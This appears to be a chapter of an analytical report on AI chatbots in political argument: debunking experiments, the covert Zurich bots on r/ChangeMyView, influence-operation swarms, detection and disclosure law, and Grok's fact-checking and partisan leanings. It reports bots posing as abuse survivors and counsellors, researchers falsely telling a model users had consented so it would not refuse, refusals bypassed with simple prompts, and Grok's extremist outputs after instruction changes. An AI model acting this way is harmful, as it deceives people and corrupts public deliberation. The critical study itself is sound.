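If the explanation is right, limiting agents to accurate claims would favour the truth in disputes over settled facts. How far it would move committed partisans is a separate question. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election, and had chatbots dispute these claims before the 2024 election. A fact-based version responded to each person's own evidence, and a value-based version also fitted its arguments to values the person had described earlier.

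The fact-based version lowered people's belief that fraud had changed the result. Belief was 3.7 points out of 100 lower than with a chatbot that contradicted people without giving reasons, and 3.6 points lower than with a debate about cats and dogs. The value-based version, which the researchers used only in the first experiment, lowered belief by 2.4 points compared with the chatbot that gave no reasons, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

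Hopkins and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions, but the 95% interval for the 1.3-point gap runs from about −1.2 to 3.8, so the fact-based version could be considerably better. The experiment also did not compare facts with values, because both versions checked people's claims.

These effects are about a third of the 10.6 points that Costello, Pennycook and Rand found among people who believed in fraud in the same election. People may have been more defensive because the next election was approaching. Neither version significantly increased trust that officials would count the 2024 votes fairly or reduced affective polarisation. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a University of Maryland thesis, reports that most participants finished with views "indistinguishable from those they began with".

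Chatbots have less evidence to offer when the facts are not yet known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within 11 days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A chatbot lowered people's belief in their own conspiracy theories by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, and by about 6 points more than a list of the known facts did. After the attack on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the chatbot relied less on facts than chatbots had when they debunked older theories. It more often urged caution, asked questions and recommended credible sources.

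That is sensible advice however the facts turn out, but the researchers had instructed the model to reduce belief. People came to doubt, among other statements, that there were "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind the attack, which could easily have been true given how little officials had disclosed. An agent in such a discussion should probably help people stay uncertain.

Accuracy rules help least when a dispute is about values. Ruth and the shopkeepers might agree on how many customers drive and how many children walk to the library, yet still disagree about how much trade the town should give up for the children's safety. A rule against false claims would forbid a chatbot to invent a figure for lost sales, but would allow it to give Ruth twenty accurate facts in favour of the cars and none against. Similarly, a chatbot that checks facts in a public thread can confirm every figure in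 a post that leaves out one side of the dispute.

An operator could also require the agent to give the best evidence for each side. Someone would then have to decide which sides there are and what the best evidence for each is, much as the developers of ArgumentBot had to decide which arguments belonged on its list.

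## The covert bots on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum

A chatbot can mislead people about who is speaking as well as about the facts. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran covert chatbots on r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. The chatbots argued with people who had not agreed to be in an experiment, and some of the chatbots claimed to be rape survivors or trauma counsellors. The researchers found that the chatbots' comments changed people's views three to six times as often as human comments did. After a public outcry, they decided not to publish.

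### The forum and its delta

On ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) quotes the forum's description of its posters as people who "accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view". Every direct reply has to challenge some part of the post, while replies further down may agree with it. Posters whose view is changed by a comment reply to it with a delta (∆) and explain how their view changed. A program confirms the delta and keeps a public ranking of the people who have earned the most.

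A delta can mark a small revision. If Ruth posted her proposal for Market Street and Priya argued for closing it only until noon, Ruth could give Priya a delta and still want a closure. Because the poster has to explain the change, a delta is better evidence of deliberative persuasion than a rating on a scale. But posters probably give some deltas only out of courtesy, and nobody asks them a month later whether the new view has lasted. People who ask for counter-arguments are probably easier to persuade than most.

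### From a post to a bot's comment

The researchers describe their procedure in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025):

1. An LLM with web search discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions.
3. In the personalised condition, an LLM read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
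4. LLMs wrote 16 draft replies.
5. Another LLM compared the drafts in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
6. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, typically of about a quarter of an hour.

A researcher also checked every comment for harmful content.

| Condition | What the LLM had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
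|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised | The post and the guesses about the poster | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, after extra training on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Many of the comments contained invented biographies. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one bot that described being a male victim of statutory rape at 15, another that criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used an LLM to code the archive's 1,532 comments and found that 657 (43%) claimed a first-person identity.

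Bots outside the personalised condition must also have invented some of these identities, although The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* suggests that the identities were part of that condition. If each condition produced a third of the archive, the personalised bots wrote only about 511 of the comments, which is too few to account for all the identities.

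The tournament may have encouraged this. If each draft independently had a one in ten chance of containing a made-up personal experience, the chance that at least one of 16 drafts did would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If the judging LLM rated drafts with personal testimony as more persuasive, it would usually have had a made-up example to choose.

### Why one count gives 7.7% and another 17%

The Decoder also reports that the bots posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. This is less than half the rate in two of the three conditions, but the two sets of figures count different things.

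| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,783 | All the bots' comments |
| 137 | Deltas for all those comments |
| 1,061 | Posts that the bots had commented on, according to the abstract |
| 478 | Those of the 1,061 posts that nobody later deleted |
| About 70 | Deltas on the 478 posts, calculated from the three rates for conditions of equal size |

The researchers analysed only the 478 surviving posts, where the overall rate was about 15%. The other 67 or so deltas must have come from elsewhere. Some may have been for comments on deleted posts, some for the bots' further replies in a discussion, and some for comments the bots posted after the researchers wrote the abstract, while the experiment was still running.

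The public figures do not show how many belong to each group. Further replies may explain little, because Jaidka and Ahmed count 1,515 separate threads for the 1,532 comments in the archive. If by "thread" they mean a post, the bots rarely commented twice on the same post, and the abstract's total omits several hundred posts the bots commented on.

Dropping the deleted posts removed 55% of the sample, and the removed posts were probably not a random subset. Posters who lose interest or regret raising the subject are more likely to delete their posts and less likely to give a delta. If the researchers had kept all 1,061 posts and the deleted ones had earned no deltas, the rate would have been 70 in 1,061, or 6.6%. If each of the 137 deltas had gone to a different post, the rate would have been 137 in 1,061, or 12.9%.

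Both figures are more than twice the human rate of 2.7%, so the deletions alone do not explain the bots' lead, though they may have inflated it. The human rate might also fall if it included deleted posts, but the researchers do not explain how they treated deletions in calculating it.

The deletions also weaken the comparison between conditions. Random assignment made the three sets of posts similar at the start, but the posters decided which ones stayed. If some people deleted their posts because a personalised comment was so well aimed that it made them uneasy, the analysis would have left out those failures.

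### Were the bots better than people?

The human success rate depends heavily on which comments are counted. The Zurich researchers used only direct replies to the post and counted a reply as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it, which favors people because a reply gets credit for what happens later. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) counted every comment on the forum's social and political posts over nine years. Of 3,690,687 comments, 38,165 (about 1%) earned a delta, but many of the others were not attempts to persuade the poster.

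The larger problem is that the researchers randomly assigned posts to three kinds of bot but none to a human. People choose which posts to answer, and many write a quick objection and leave. The bots skipped posts about recent events, and each comment they posted had been selected over other drafts in a tournament. The bots also replied early, although the researchers report that the results held when they accounted for timing.

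Comparing the bots with individual users addresses some of this. Among people who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, the generic and personalised bots had higher success rates than about 99%. They also did better than 96% to 98% of the "experts", who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year. Even the community-aligned bots did better than three quarters of the experts. Experienced debaters still choose their topics, but few are likely to be careless, so this comparison is the best evidence that the bots were unusually persuasive. It is also consistent with the controlled experiments in which AI systems outperformed champion debaters.

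A high success rate still does not show how many additional people changed their minds. Suppose a bot earned a delta by telling Ruth about the car park behind the shops, but Owen would have made the same point an hour later. Ruth would have changed her mind without the bot. To measure the bots' effect, the researchers could have left a random third of the posts without a bot and compared the share of posters in each group who gave anyone a delta.

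The setting was also unusually favourable, because every poster on ChangeMyView had just asked for arguments on the topic the bot addressed. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested, by contrast, had to wait for its topic to come up.

### Personal details, real and invented

The personalised bots' rate was only 1.2 percentage points higher than the generic bots'. With about 160 posts per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −7 to 10 points, so the experiment could have missed a useful gain. But the much larger British study of political persuasion also found that tailoring arguments to the person added very little. The guesses about posters covered just five broad traits, and a richer profile might have helped more.

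The model trained on comments that had earned deltas was about half as successful as the generic bots, a difference that is only just statistically significant. It may have learned the weaknesses of those comments along with their style, or become worse at building an argument. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

The invented biographies could have mattered more than either technique. When a bot claims to have worked at a shelter, readers cannot check this evidence and may feel rude questioning it. No condition barred the bots from making such claims, so the experiment does not show how persuasive a covert agent would be if it hid that it was a machine but otherwise told the truth.

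The archive can't show whether the false biographies made the comments more persuasive either. Researchers could compare how often comments with and without a biography earned deltas, but the bots may have invented experiences more often for some topics than for others. Bots debated both sexual violence and Costco's roast chicken, for example, and the first topic invites more personal testimony. To isolate the effect of the biographies, researchers would have to forbid them in a random half of the comments, preferably in a study whose participants had consented.

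Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis is more informative about the quality of the discussion. The bots disagreed with the poster in 93% of comments, partly because the forum requires direct replies to challenge the post. They conceded something in 73% and referred to outside sources in 75%, whereas earlier studies found that most human comments on the forum appealed to no authority. This comparison with human comments is indirect because Jaidka and Ahmed did not code any from the same threads.

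Even comments with a false life story could score well on the DQI, which does not measure sincerity.

### The dispute over consent

The researchers argued that the deception was necessary. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports their claim that studies with consent cannot show how people behave when they don't know that someone is trying to persuade them, as would happen if "bad actors" ran the bots. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments and apologised, but considered their research question important enough to justify breaking it. They also pointed out that the forum's users ask for arguments against their own views.

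The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators said they would have refused permission, and noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on its users. Using a downloaded copy avoids the ethical problem but cannot show whether a real poster would have changed their mind. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands.

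The ethics approval was weaker than the researchers suggest in their abstract, which says the university's ethics committee approved the study. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that in April 2024 the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The researchers told participants nothing until they had collected the data, and they broke the platform's rules.

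The moderators also complained, in a passage quoted by Search Engine Journal, that the committee had authorised "values based arguments" but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The researchers falsely told the profiling LLM that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy, according to the instructions printed in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. They presumably wanted to keep the model from refusing.

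The university gave the study's leader a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University saw harm to the forum itself, because people who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop taking part in good faith.

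The necessity argument justifies, at most, hiding which comments came from an AI. It does not justify the false biographies, because the researchers could have forbidden them and still kept the AI comments hidden. People can also consent to a study without knowing its exact purpose, as the participants of Velez and colleagues did. A forum could agree to host some unlabelled AI comments for a few months and let members opt out. Members would be more suspicious than usual, which would make the results less realistic. The forum might also refuse, but expecting a refusal is a poor reason for not asking.

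The researchers also justify the experiment by the value of its findings. But it had no random human comparison, no group of posts without bots, and no rule against bots inventing personal histories. With these, the researchers could have learned more without doing more ethical harm.

### What happened afterwards

The researchers decided not to publish. In a later apology, they wrote that they regretted the distress and had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The university promised an investigation and a stricter review process that would include coordinating with online communities before experiments. It declined to name the researchers or their department.

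The forum was still active in March 2026, with 1.1 million weekly visitors, but visitor numbers do not show whether its users trust each other as much as before.

The scandal did not settle what other researchers consider acceptable, either. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), which appeared in July, describes automated accounts that gave awards to Reddit users. Some accounts introduced themselves as bots, while others ran on the same software but posed as humans. The researchers did not obtain informed consent because they wanted realistic interactions, and they did not inform people afterwards because they thought few would remember the award. An unexpected award is far less intrusive than a false story of abuse, but both teams cited realism as a reason for not obtaining consent.

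### Many accounts and one operator

The Zurich bots worked separately and rarely appeared in the same thread. Coordinated agents could also support one another, as Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article that *Science* published in January 2026. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision.

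Covert bots can create a false consensus. Suppose twelve residents discuss Market Street online, eight for the closure and four against. An operator adds ten accounts, each with a name, a job and its own reason to keep the cars. The thread now shows fourteen people against and eight in favour. Priya may sensibly treat the number of neighbours who share a worry as evidence that it is serious, but ten of the fourteen opponents are accounts run by one person. Software can detect the repeated text that older bot networks often posted, but an LLM can make every post different.

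The operations that AI companies have documented were less autonomous than those Schroeder and colleagues describe as possible. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial service had used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on Facebook and X. The service used Claude to write for the accounts and to decide when each should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but no post went viral. In June 2025, OpenAI described an operation, probably from China, that used its models to write both social media posts and the replies to them, so that the posts seemed to attract discussion.

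In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a user with links to Chinese law enforcement, whose notes described an operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. An operation that still needs hundreds of people is not yet a swarm in Schroeder and colleagues' sense. But companies can report only on people who use their own services, not on operators who run downloadable models on private computers, so their reports give only a minimum count of such operations.

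### The limits of detection

Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts the Zurich researchers started with, so the accounts could still read the forum but nobody else could see their posts. This is consistent with Reddit's later statement that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. The other 13 kept posting for months, and the researchers report that no user ever voiced suspicion that an AI had written the accounts' comments.

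Even an accurate detector of single comments could flag more people than bots, because the bots wrote so few of the forum's comments. According to Ho, the researchers put their output at 10 to 15 posts a day, in a forum that averaged 7,000. (This must be the total for all 13 accounts, because 1,783 comments in four months is about 15 a day.) A detector that caught 95% of the bots' comments and wrongly flagged only 1% of human ones would flag about 12 bot comments and 70 human comments a day, so about six out of seven flags would be wrong.

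Platforms can do better by looking at how accounts behave over time and whether they act together. They can also ask for proof that a person is behind an account. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that Reddit asks for this proof only when it already suspects a bot, so an agent that arouses no suspicion is never tested. Passing the test shows only that a person controls the account, and that person may be pasting in an LLM's replies. Checking everyone would catch more bots but might drive away people who depend on anonymity, including real survivors of abuse.

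Votes are another weak point. Novaknown found upvotes on sale for two cents each and estimates that 40 cents' worth can lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. A covert operator could therefore reach people who never open the forum, through chatbot answers.

### What disclosure laws require

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest rule. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If an organisation publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, it must also disclose that AI generated the text, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

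Article 50 could not have covered the Zurich experiment, which ended more than a year before the rule applied. If someone repeated the experiment today, being in Switzerland would not exempt them, because the Act also covers providers and users outside the EU whose systems produce output for use in the EU. But the Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The researchers could argue that their software qualified, while critics could reply that it ran mostly on commercial models and acted on the public. A company or campaign that ran the same bots could not claim the research exemption.

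Jaidka and Ahmed point to Article 5 of the Act, which bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and impair informed decisions. This ban took effect on 2 February 2025, while the bots were still posting. It applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. That would be hard to show for a changed opinion about teachers' pay, but perhaps less hard for a false story told to a victim of abuse. The research exemption could apply here too.

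California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. The Zurich researchers did neither, so the law would not have covered them. They could also have disputed that their accounts were bots, because the law defines a bot as an account where all or nearly all of the posts are not the result of a person, and a researcher had reviewed every comment.

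If Ruth's town were in California, the law could apply to covert bots that campaigned before a local ballot about Market Street, but it would not apply to the same bots in a council consultation, where much of the deliberation takes place.

An agent can be useful even if it must disclose that it is an AI. The moderating bot in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* still added arguments when it was labeled as AI. Labels on the Zurich bots would have revealed that their biographies were false. But a disclosure rule constrains only operators who obey the law or fear being caught, and the 13 remaining Zurich accounts came to light because the researchers reported themselves.

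Jaidka and Ahmed therefore want independent auditors to examine how AI systems make themselves credible, as well as whether they disclose that they are AI. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends the right to study technology's effects on society, wants people to know when someone has systematically influenced them, whether a scientist, a company or a private person with an LLM. It suggests that transparency provisions like those in Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act could help.

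## Grok in political threads on X

Grok takes part in public arguments under its own name, so readers can tell that its posts come from a machine. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the chatbot in November 2023 and opened it to all users of X, the social network Musk also owns, in December 2024, according to DW. Since March 2025, people have been able to bring it into any thread. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) notes that users quickly began using it to check facts, although it was not mainly intended for that.

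### From a tag to a public answer

Users who doubt a post can reply with a question such as "@grok is this true?", and Grok posts a public answer underneath. It can interpret pictures as well as text, and search the web and recent posts on X. Since March 2026, users have also been able to tap the Grok logo on a post, according to BASENOR's *Grok Can Now Fact-Check Any X Post* (2026).

Suppose Priya posts that most of Market Street's Saturday customers come by car, and Owen asks Grok whether this is true. If nobody has counted how many do, Grok may find national figures on shopping trips and answer about shoppers in general.

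In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 requests and replies from Grok's first twelve weeks in X's threads, March to May 2025, and used an LLM to sort the requests by purpose. Just over half were for information (36.6%) or verification of a claim (17.8%). In another 12.5%, classed as debate, people challenged a view or wanted arguments for one, and 9.9% were jokes. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads, and 38% of the exchanges touched on politics.

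Most people tried Grok only once. Debate made up 18.6% of repeat users' requests, compared with 10.3% of one-time users' requests, so Grok's role in arguments may have grown since the novelty wore off.

Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, gathered 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025 and conclude that people often call on Grok to judge between opposing sides. One user, for example, asked it to choose between three Nigerian politicians on competence, capacity and credibility, and Grok named Peter Obi. They base this conclusion on the most common topics and a reading of examples, which shows that people use Grok this way but not how often. The 12.5% is a rough guide to the frequency, though it includes people who only wanted support for their own side.

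### Who reads the answers

Half of Grok's replies in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views or fewer, and the median reply got no likes, reposts or replies. In Migliarini and colleagues' threads, however, Grok's posts averaged 38.8 likes. The samples differ, but the main reason for the contrast is probably that a few replies under famous people's posts reach huge audiences and raise the average.

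Within the same thread, Grok's posts received 37.5% fewer replies and 8.3% fewer likes than people's posts. Migliarini and colleagues infer that Grok discourages discussion. The data don't establish this, because people who don't reply to Grok may still be replying to each other. But the inference is consistent with Tomaino's finding that people argue back less when they know they are talking to an AI.

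### Corrections without insults

People who correct others on X often get abuse for it. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that they made through Grok, with ten of each kind on each of five topics, including election denial and vaccines. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on their author, compared with none of the corrections made through Grok.

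Chance cannot explain a difference that large, although with only 50 cases the true rate of attacks on Grok users could be as high as about 7%. But the two kinds of correction also differed in many ways besides Grok's involvement.

Caramancion counted "is this true?" as a correction through Grok if the user asked it under a false claim. Asking a question doesn't tell anyone they are wrong, so it might draw few insults even if Grok never answered. People who ask Grok may also be calmer than those who write a rebuttal, or have fewer followers to notice them. The study recorded only attacks on the user, not insults aimed at Grok.

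The selection rules are another problem, because every correction in the sample needed at least one reply. A human correction qualified only if someone else had replied, but Grok's own answer could qualify a request to Grok. Some of the 50 Grok corrections may therefore have had no human replies, and so no replies in which people could have insulted the user.

A larger sample would allow researchers to compare corrections of similar tone and reach; ten of each kind per topic is too few for this. It would not remove differences they cannot observe, such as how much users wanted to argue. An experiment could do that by asking volunteers to correct false posts and randomly assigning them to use either their own words or Grok.

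### How accurate the answers are

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests made on X to Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI company's bot, between February and September 2025. They compared a sample of the answers with professional fact-checkers' ratings.

| Comparison | 100 posts (February 2026 version) | 188 posts (September 2026 version) |
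|---|---|---|
| Grok and a fact-checker agree | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Two fact-checkers agree | 64.0% | 59.3% |

Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other barely more often. In the later figures that Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?*, Grok agrees with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker does, though the sample is too small to rule out a gap of several percentage points.

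Other tests suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the question. In February 2026, Stanford researchers gave six chatbots multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports. Grok 4 answered 95.0% correctly, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, but the chatbots did much worse when a question's premise was slightly wrong. This matters on X, where the premise is a post that somebody already suspects is wrong.

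Claims about breaking news are also difficult to check. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims just before it published its own articles on them, so that the models could not repeat its findings. It found multiple errors and concluded that LLMs are not a foolproof way to check claims, especially during events such as the 2026 war with Iran.

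Wack and Warren examined a 10% sample of requests from January and February 2026. Half of Grok's answers arrived within 59 seconds, compared with 2.68 minutes in Bobek and colleagues' data. Of the answers, 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. The lack of named sources may be a bigger weakness for discussion than the errors, because people can't examine or dispute the evidence for an answer without knowing where it came from.

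### Corrections across party lines

A chatbot that referees political arguments is useful only if both sides accept its decisions. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, asked a chatbot about each one, and then rated their trust again. The study used two GPT-5.1 chatbots, one with a left-leaning persona and one with a right-leaning persona, and each could search only news sites that shared its leaning.

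Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, even when the chatbot's politics were opposed to the participant's. However, when a true headline was politically distant from the participant, a chatbot from the other side raised trust in it less than a moderate one did. The chatbot's perceived politics made no difference for false headlines.

People also followed the chatbots' wrong answers, and even inconclusive answers changed their trust. Their willingness to accept a correction from the other side therefore doesn't show that they had checked it. They rated each headline right after reading a verdict, which may have prompted them to give the expected answer.

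Unlike He and colleagues' unnamed chatbots, Grok has a reputation. *@Grok Is This True?* also reports a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which fact-checks from LLMs made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Grok's name appears on every answer it gives on X, so responses there are likely to depend on party too.

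People also choose a fact-checking bot partly by party. Those who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. The two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. In 13.6% of cases, one called a claim true and the other called it false, so each side of a dispute could find a bot to support it.

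### Grok names the Republican

In October 2026 the research group Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in the coming American elections. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. Yam News's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026), which went through the published data, reports that the main sample had 479 races and that Convovo put the question to each model three times per race.

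| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Refusal | 375 | 313 |
| Other | 24 | 13 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The percentages cover only answers that named a candidate from one of the two main parties. Even as a share of all answers, Grok named the Republican 66% of the time and GPT named the Democrat 75% of the time.

Convovo used the developer interface, which lets programmers connect a model to their own software, and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. The ordinary Grok and ChatGPT apps refused the same question. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is designed to be objective by default and that the test does not reflect how people normally use it. But according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), Parikh got past the apps' refusals with simple prompts and received similar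 recommendations. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) also reports that chatbots recommended candidates before the midterms.

A forced choice shows which way a model leans but not how strongly. Grok could name the Republican in every race whether it rated the Republicans slightly better than the Democrats or far better. The number of races also makes the result look more broadly based than it is. Candidates of the same party tend to hold similar positions, so a model that gives most weight to immigration and taxes will make much the same choice in Ohio as in Texas. Convovo may therefore have observed something close to a single decision repeated hundreds of times.

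Convovo also did not test the version of Grok that answers in threads. That version might refuse, list both candidates' positions, or recommend one, depending on its instructions and how the user asks.

### What the models read before they chose

Both models searched the web before answering but used different sources. Grok cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and posts on X in 41%, along with neutral databases such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied mainly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, and Grok for their positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime.

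Convovo then tested 30 races with search switched off. GPT still named the Democrat in 24 and the Republican in one, and it refused in five. Grok refused in 27 and named the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is already in the trained model, whereas Grok's depends mostly on what it searches for and finds.

A further test by Convovo makes it less likely that Grok refused because, without a search, it lacked information about who was running. The test gave the models the candidates' names and parties, again without search. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. But Grok still had little information about what each candidate stood for, and a refusal does not show which way it would have leaned. Giving both models the same documents would separate the effect of the sources from that of the model.

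Even if Grok's answer depends on its sources, hidden instructions could influence which sources it uses. Every request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 900 words in English, that Convovo had not written and could not read or remove. That is long enough to include instructions about which topics to search and which websites to trust, but it could equally be technical text about how to use the search tool.

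### The same chatbot leans left in another test

Four months earlier, Grok had seemed to lean left instead. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test that used more than two dozen questions researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had developed about disputed policies. The *Post* checked which side's arguments each answer contained. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, and only right-leaning arguments on one. Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok, though marketed as conservative, used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average.

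Both results can be right. A model may have learned more left-leaning arguments from its training text and still pick Republicans after reading a conservative voter guide. Grok may also have changed between June and October. Calling Grok left-wing or right-wing is therefore too simple, and a useful measurement has to specify the task, the version and whether the model could search.

Counting arguments treats an equal number from each side as neutral. That is reasonable for a question about how high taxes should be, but if one side relies on a false claim, giving both sides equal room misleads the reader. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an argument and which side it belongs to, as with ArgumentBot's list.

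### When the owner changes the instructions

An operator can change the political views an LLM expresses without retraining it, by editing the hidden instructions it receives with every request. Grok provided two public examples in 2025. In May, it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the instructions of the bot on X and promised to publish them. In July, new instructions for Grok included not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, removed the instructions, and said the episode had lasted 16 hours.

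Neither case was a controlled experiment, but the timing and xAI's explanations make the instructions the likely cause. Both were easy to notice because the results were crude. An instruction to prefer certain newspapers would be much harder to detect from the replies, and would affect every thread at once.

Musk owns X and Grok, the chatbot that users ask to settle arguments there, and he controls the rules about what Grok reads. He is also a party to many of those arguments. Begeek puts his support for Republican candidates at more than $445 million. This does not show that he told Grok to favour Republicans, but users cannot check whether he did.

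Community Notes, X's older system for checking posts, is easier to inspect than Grok. Volunteers write notes on posts, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the program that scores them. Wack and Warren could therefore find the line of code that prevents notes from appearing if they confirm that a post is true, whereas Convovo could count Grok's hidden tokens but not read them.

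Grok may also be drawing people away from that system. According to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the expected trend in the three months after Grok became available in X's threads. That trend is a guess about what would have happened without Grok, and other changes at X could have contributed to the drop. Bobek and colleagues found no link between how often people asked Grok about a post and whether the post later got a helpful note, but because they compared posts, they would miss volunteers who had stopped contributing altogether.

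If Grok did replace the notes, X would lose some deliberation among people, because a note needs approval from raters with different views and Grok's replies don't need anyone's approval. DiResta makes a similar complaint in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* about Grokipedia, Musk's AI-written rival to Wikipedia, which she thinks "replaces deliberation with automation". *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia's articles on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament cited a smaller share of high-quality sources than Wikipedia's did.

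### The case for a shared referee

Dylan Matthews takes a more hopeful view in *Pro-social media*. He argues that social media made people's views of reality diverge by showing each of them something different, and that LLMs may make those views converge again because they give nearly everyone the same answer. His example is the killing of Renee Good by an immigration agent in Minneapolis. When users on X asked Grok whether the video showed her trying to run the agent over, it answered that she was not, although many of the conservatives in the thread wanted the opposite answer. Matthews expects other companies' models to give much the same answer because they are trained on similar text.

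A chatbot works best as a shared referee on questions such as what a video shows. The models agreed far less on the ratings that Renault and colleagues compared, and Grok and GPT recommended the same candidate in fewer than 10% of Convovo's races. A chatbot might settle how many cars use Market Street on a Saturday, but Ruth and Owen would still have to argue about whether to close the street.

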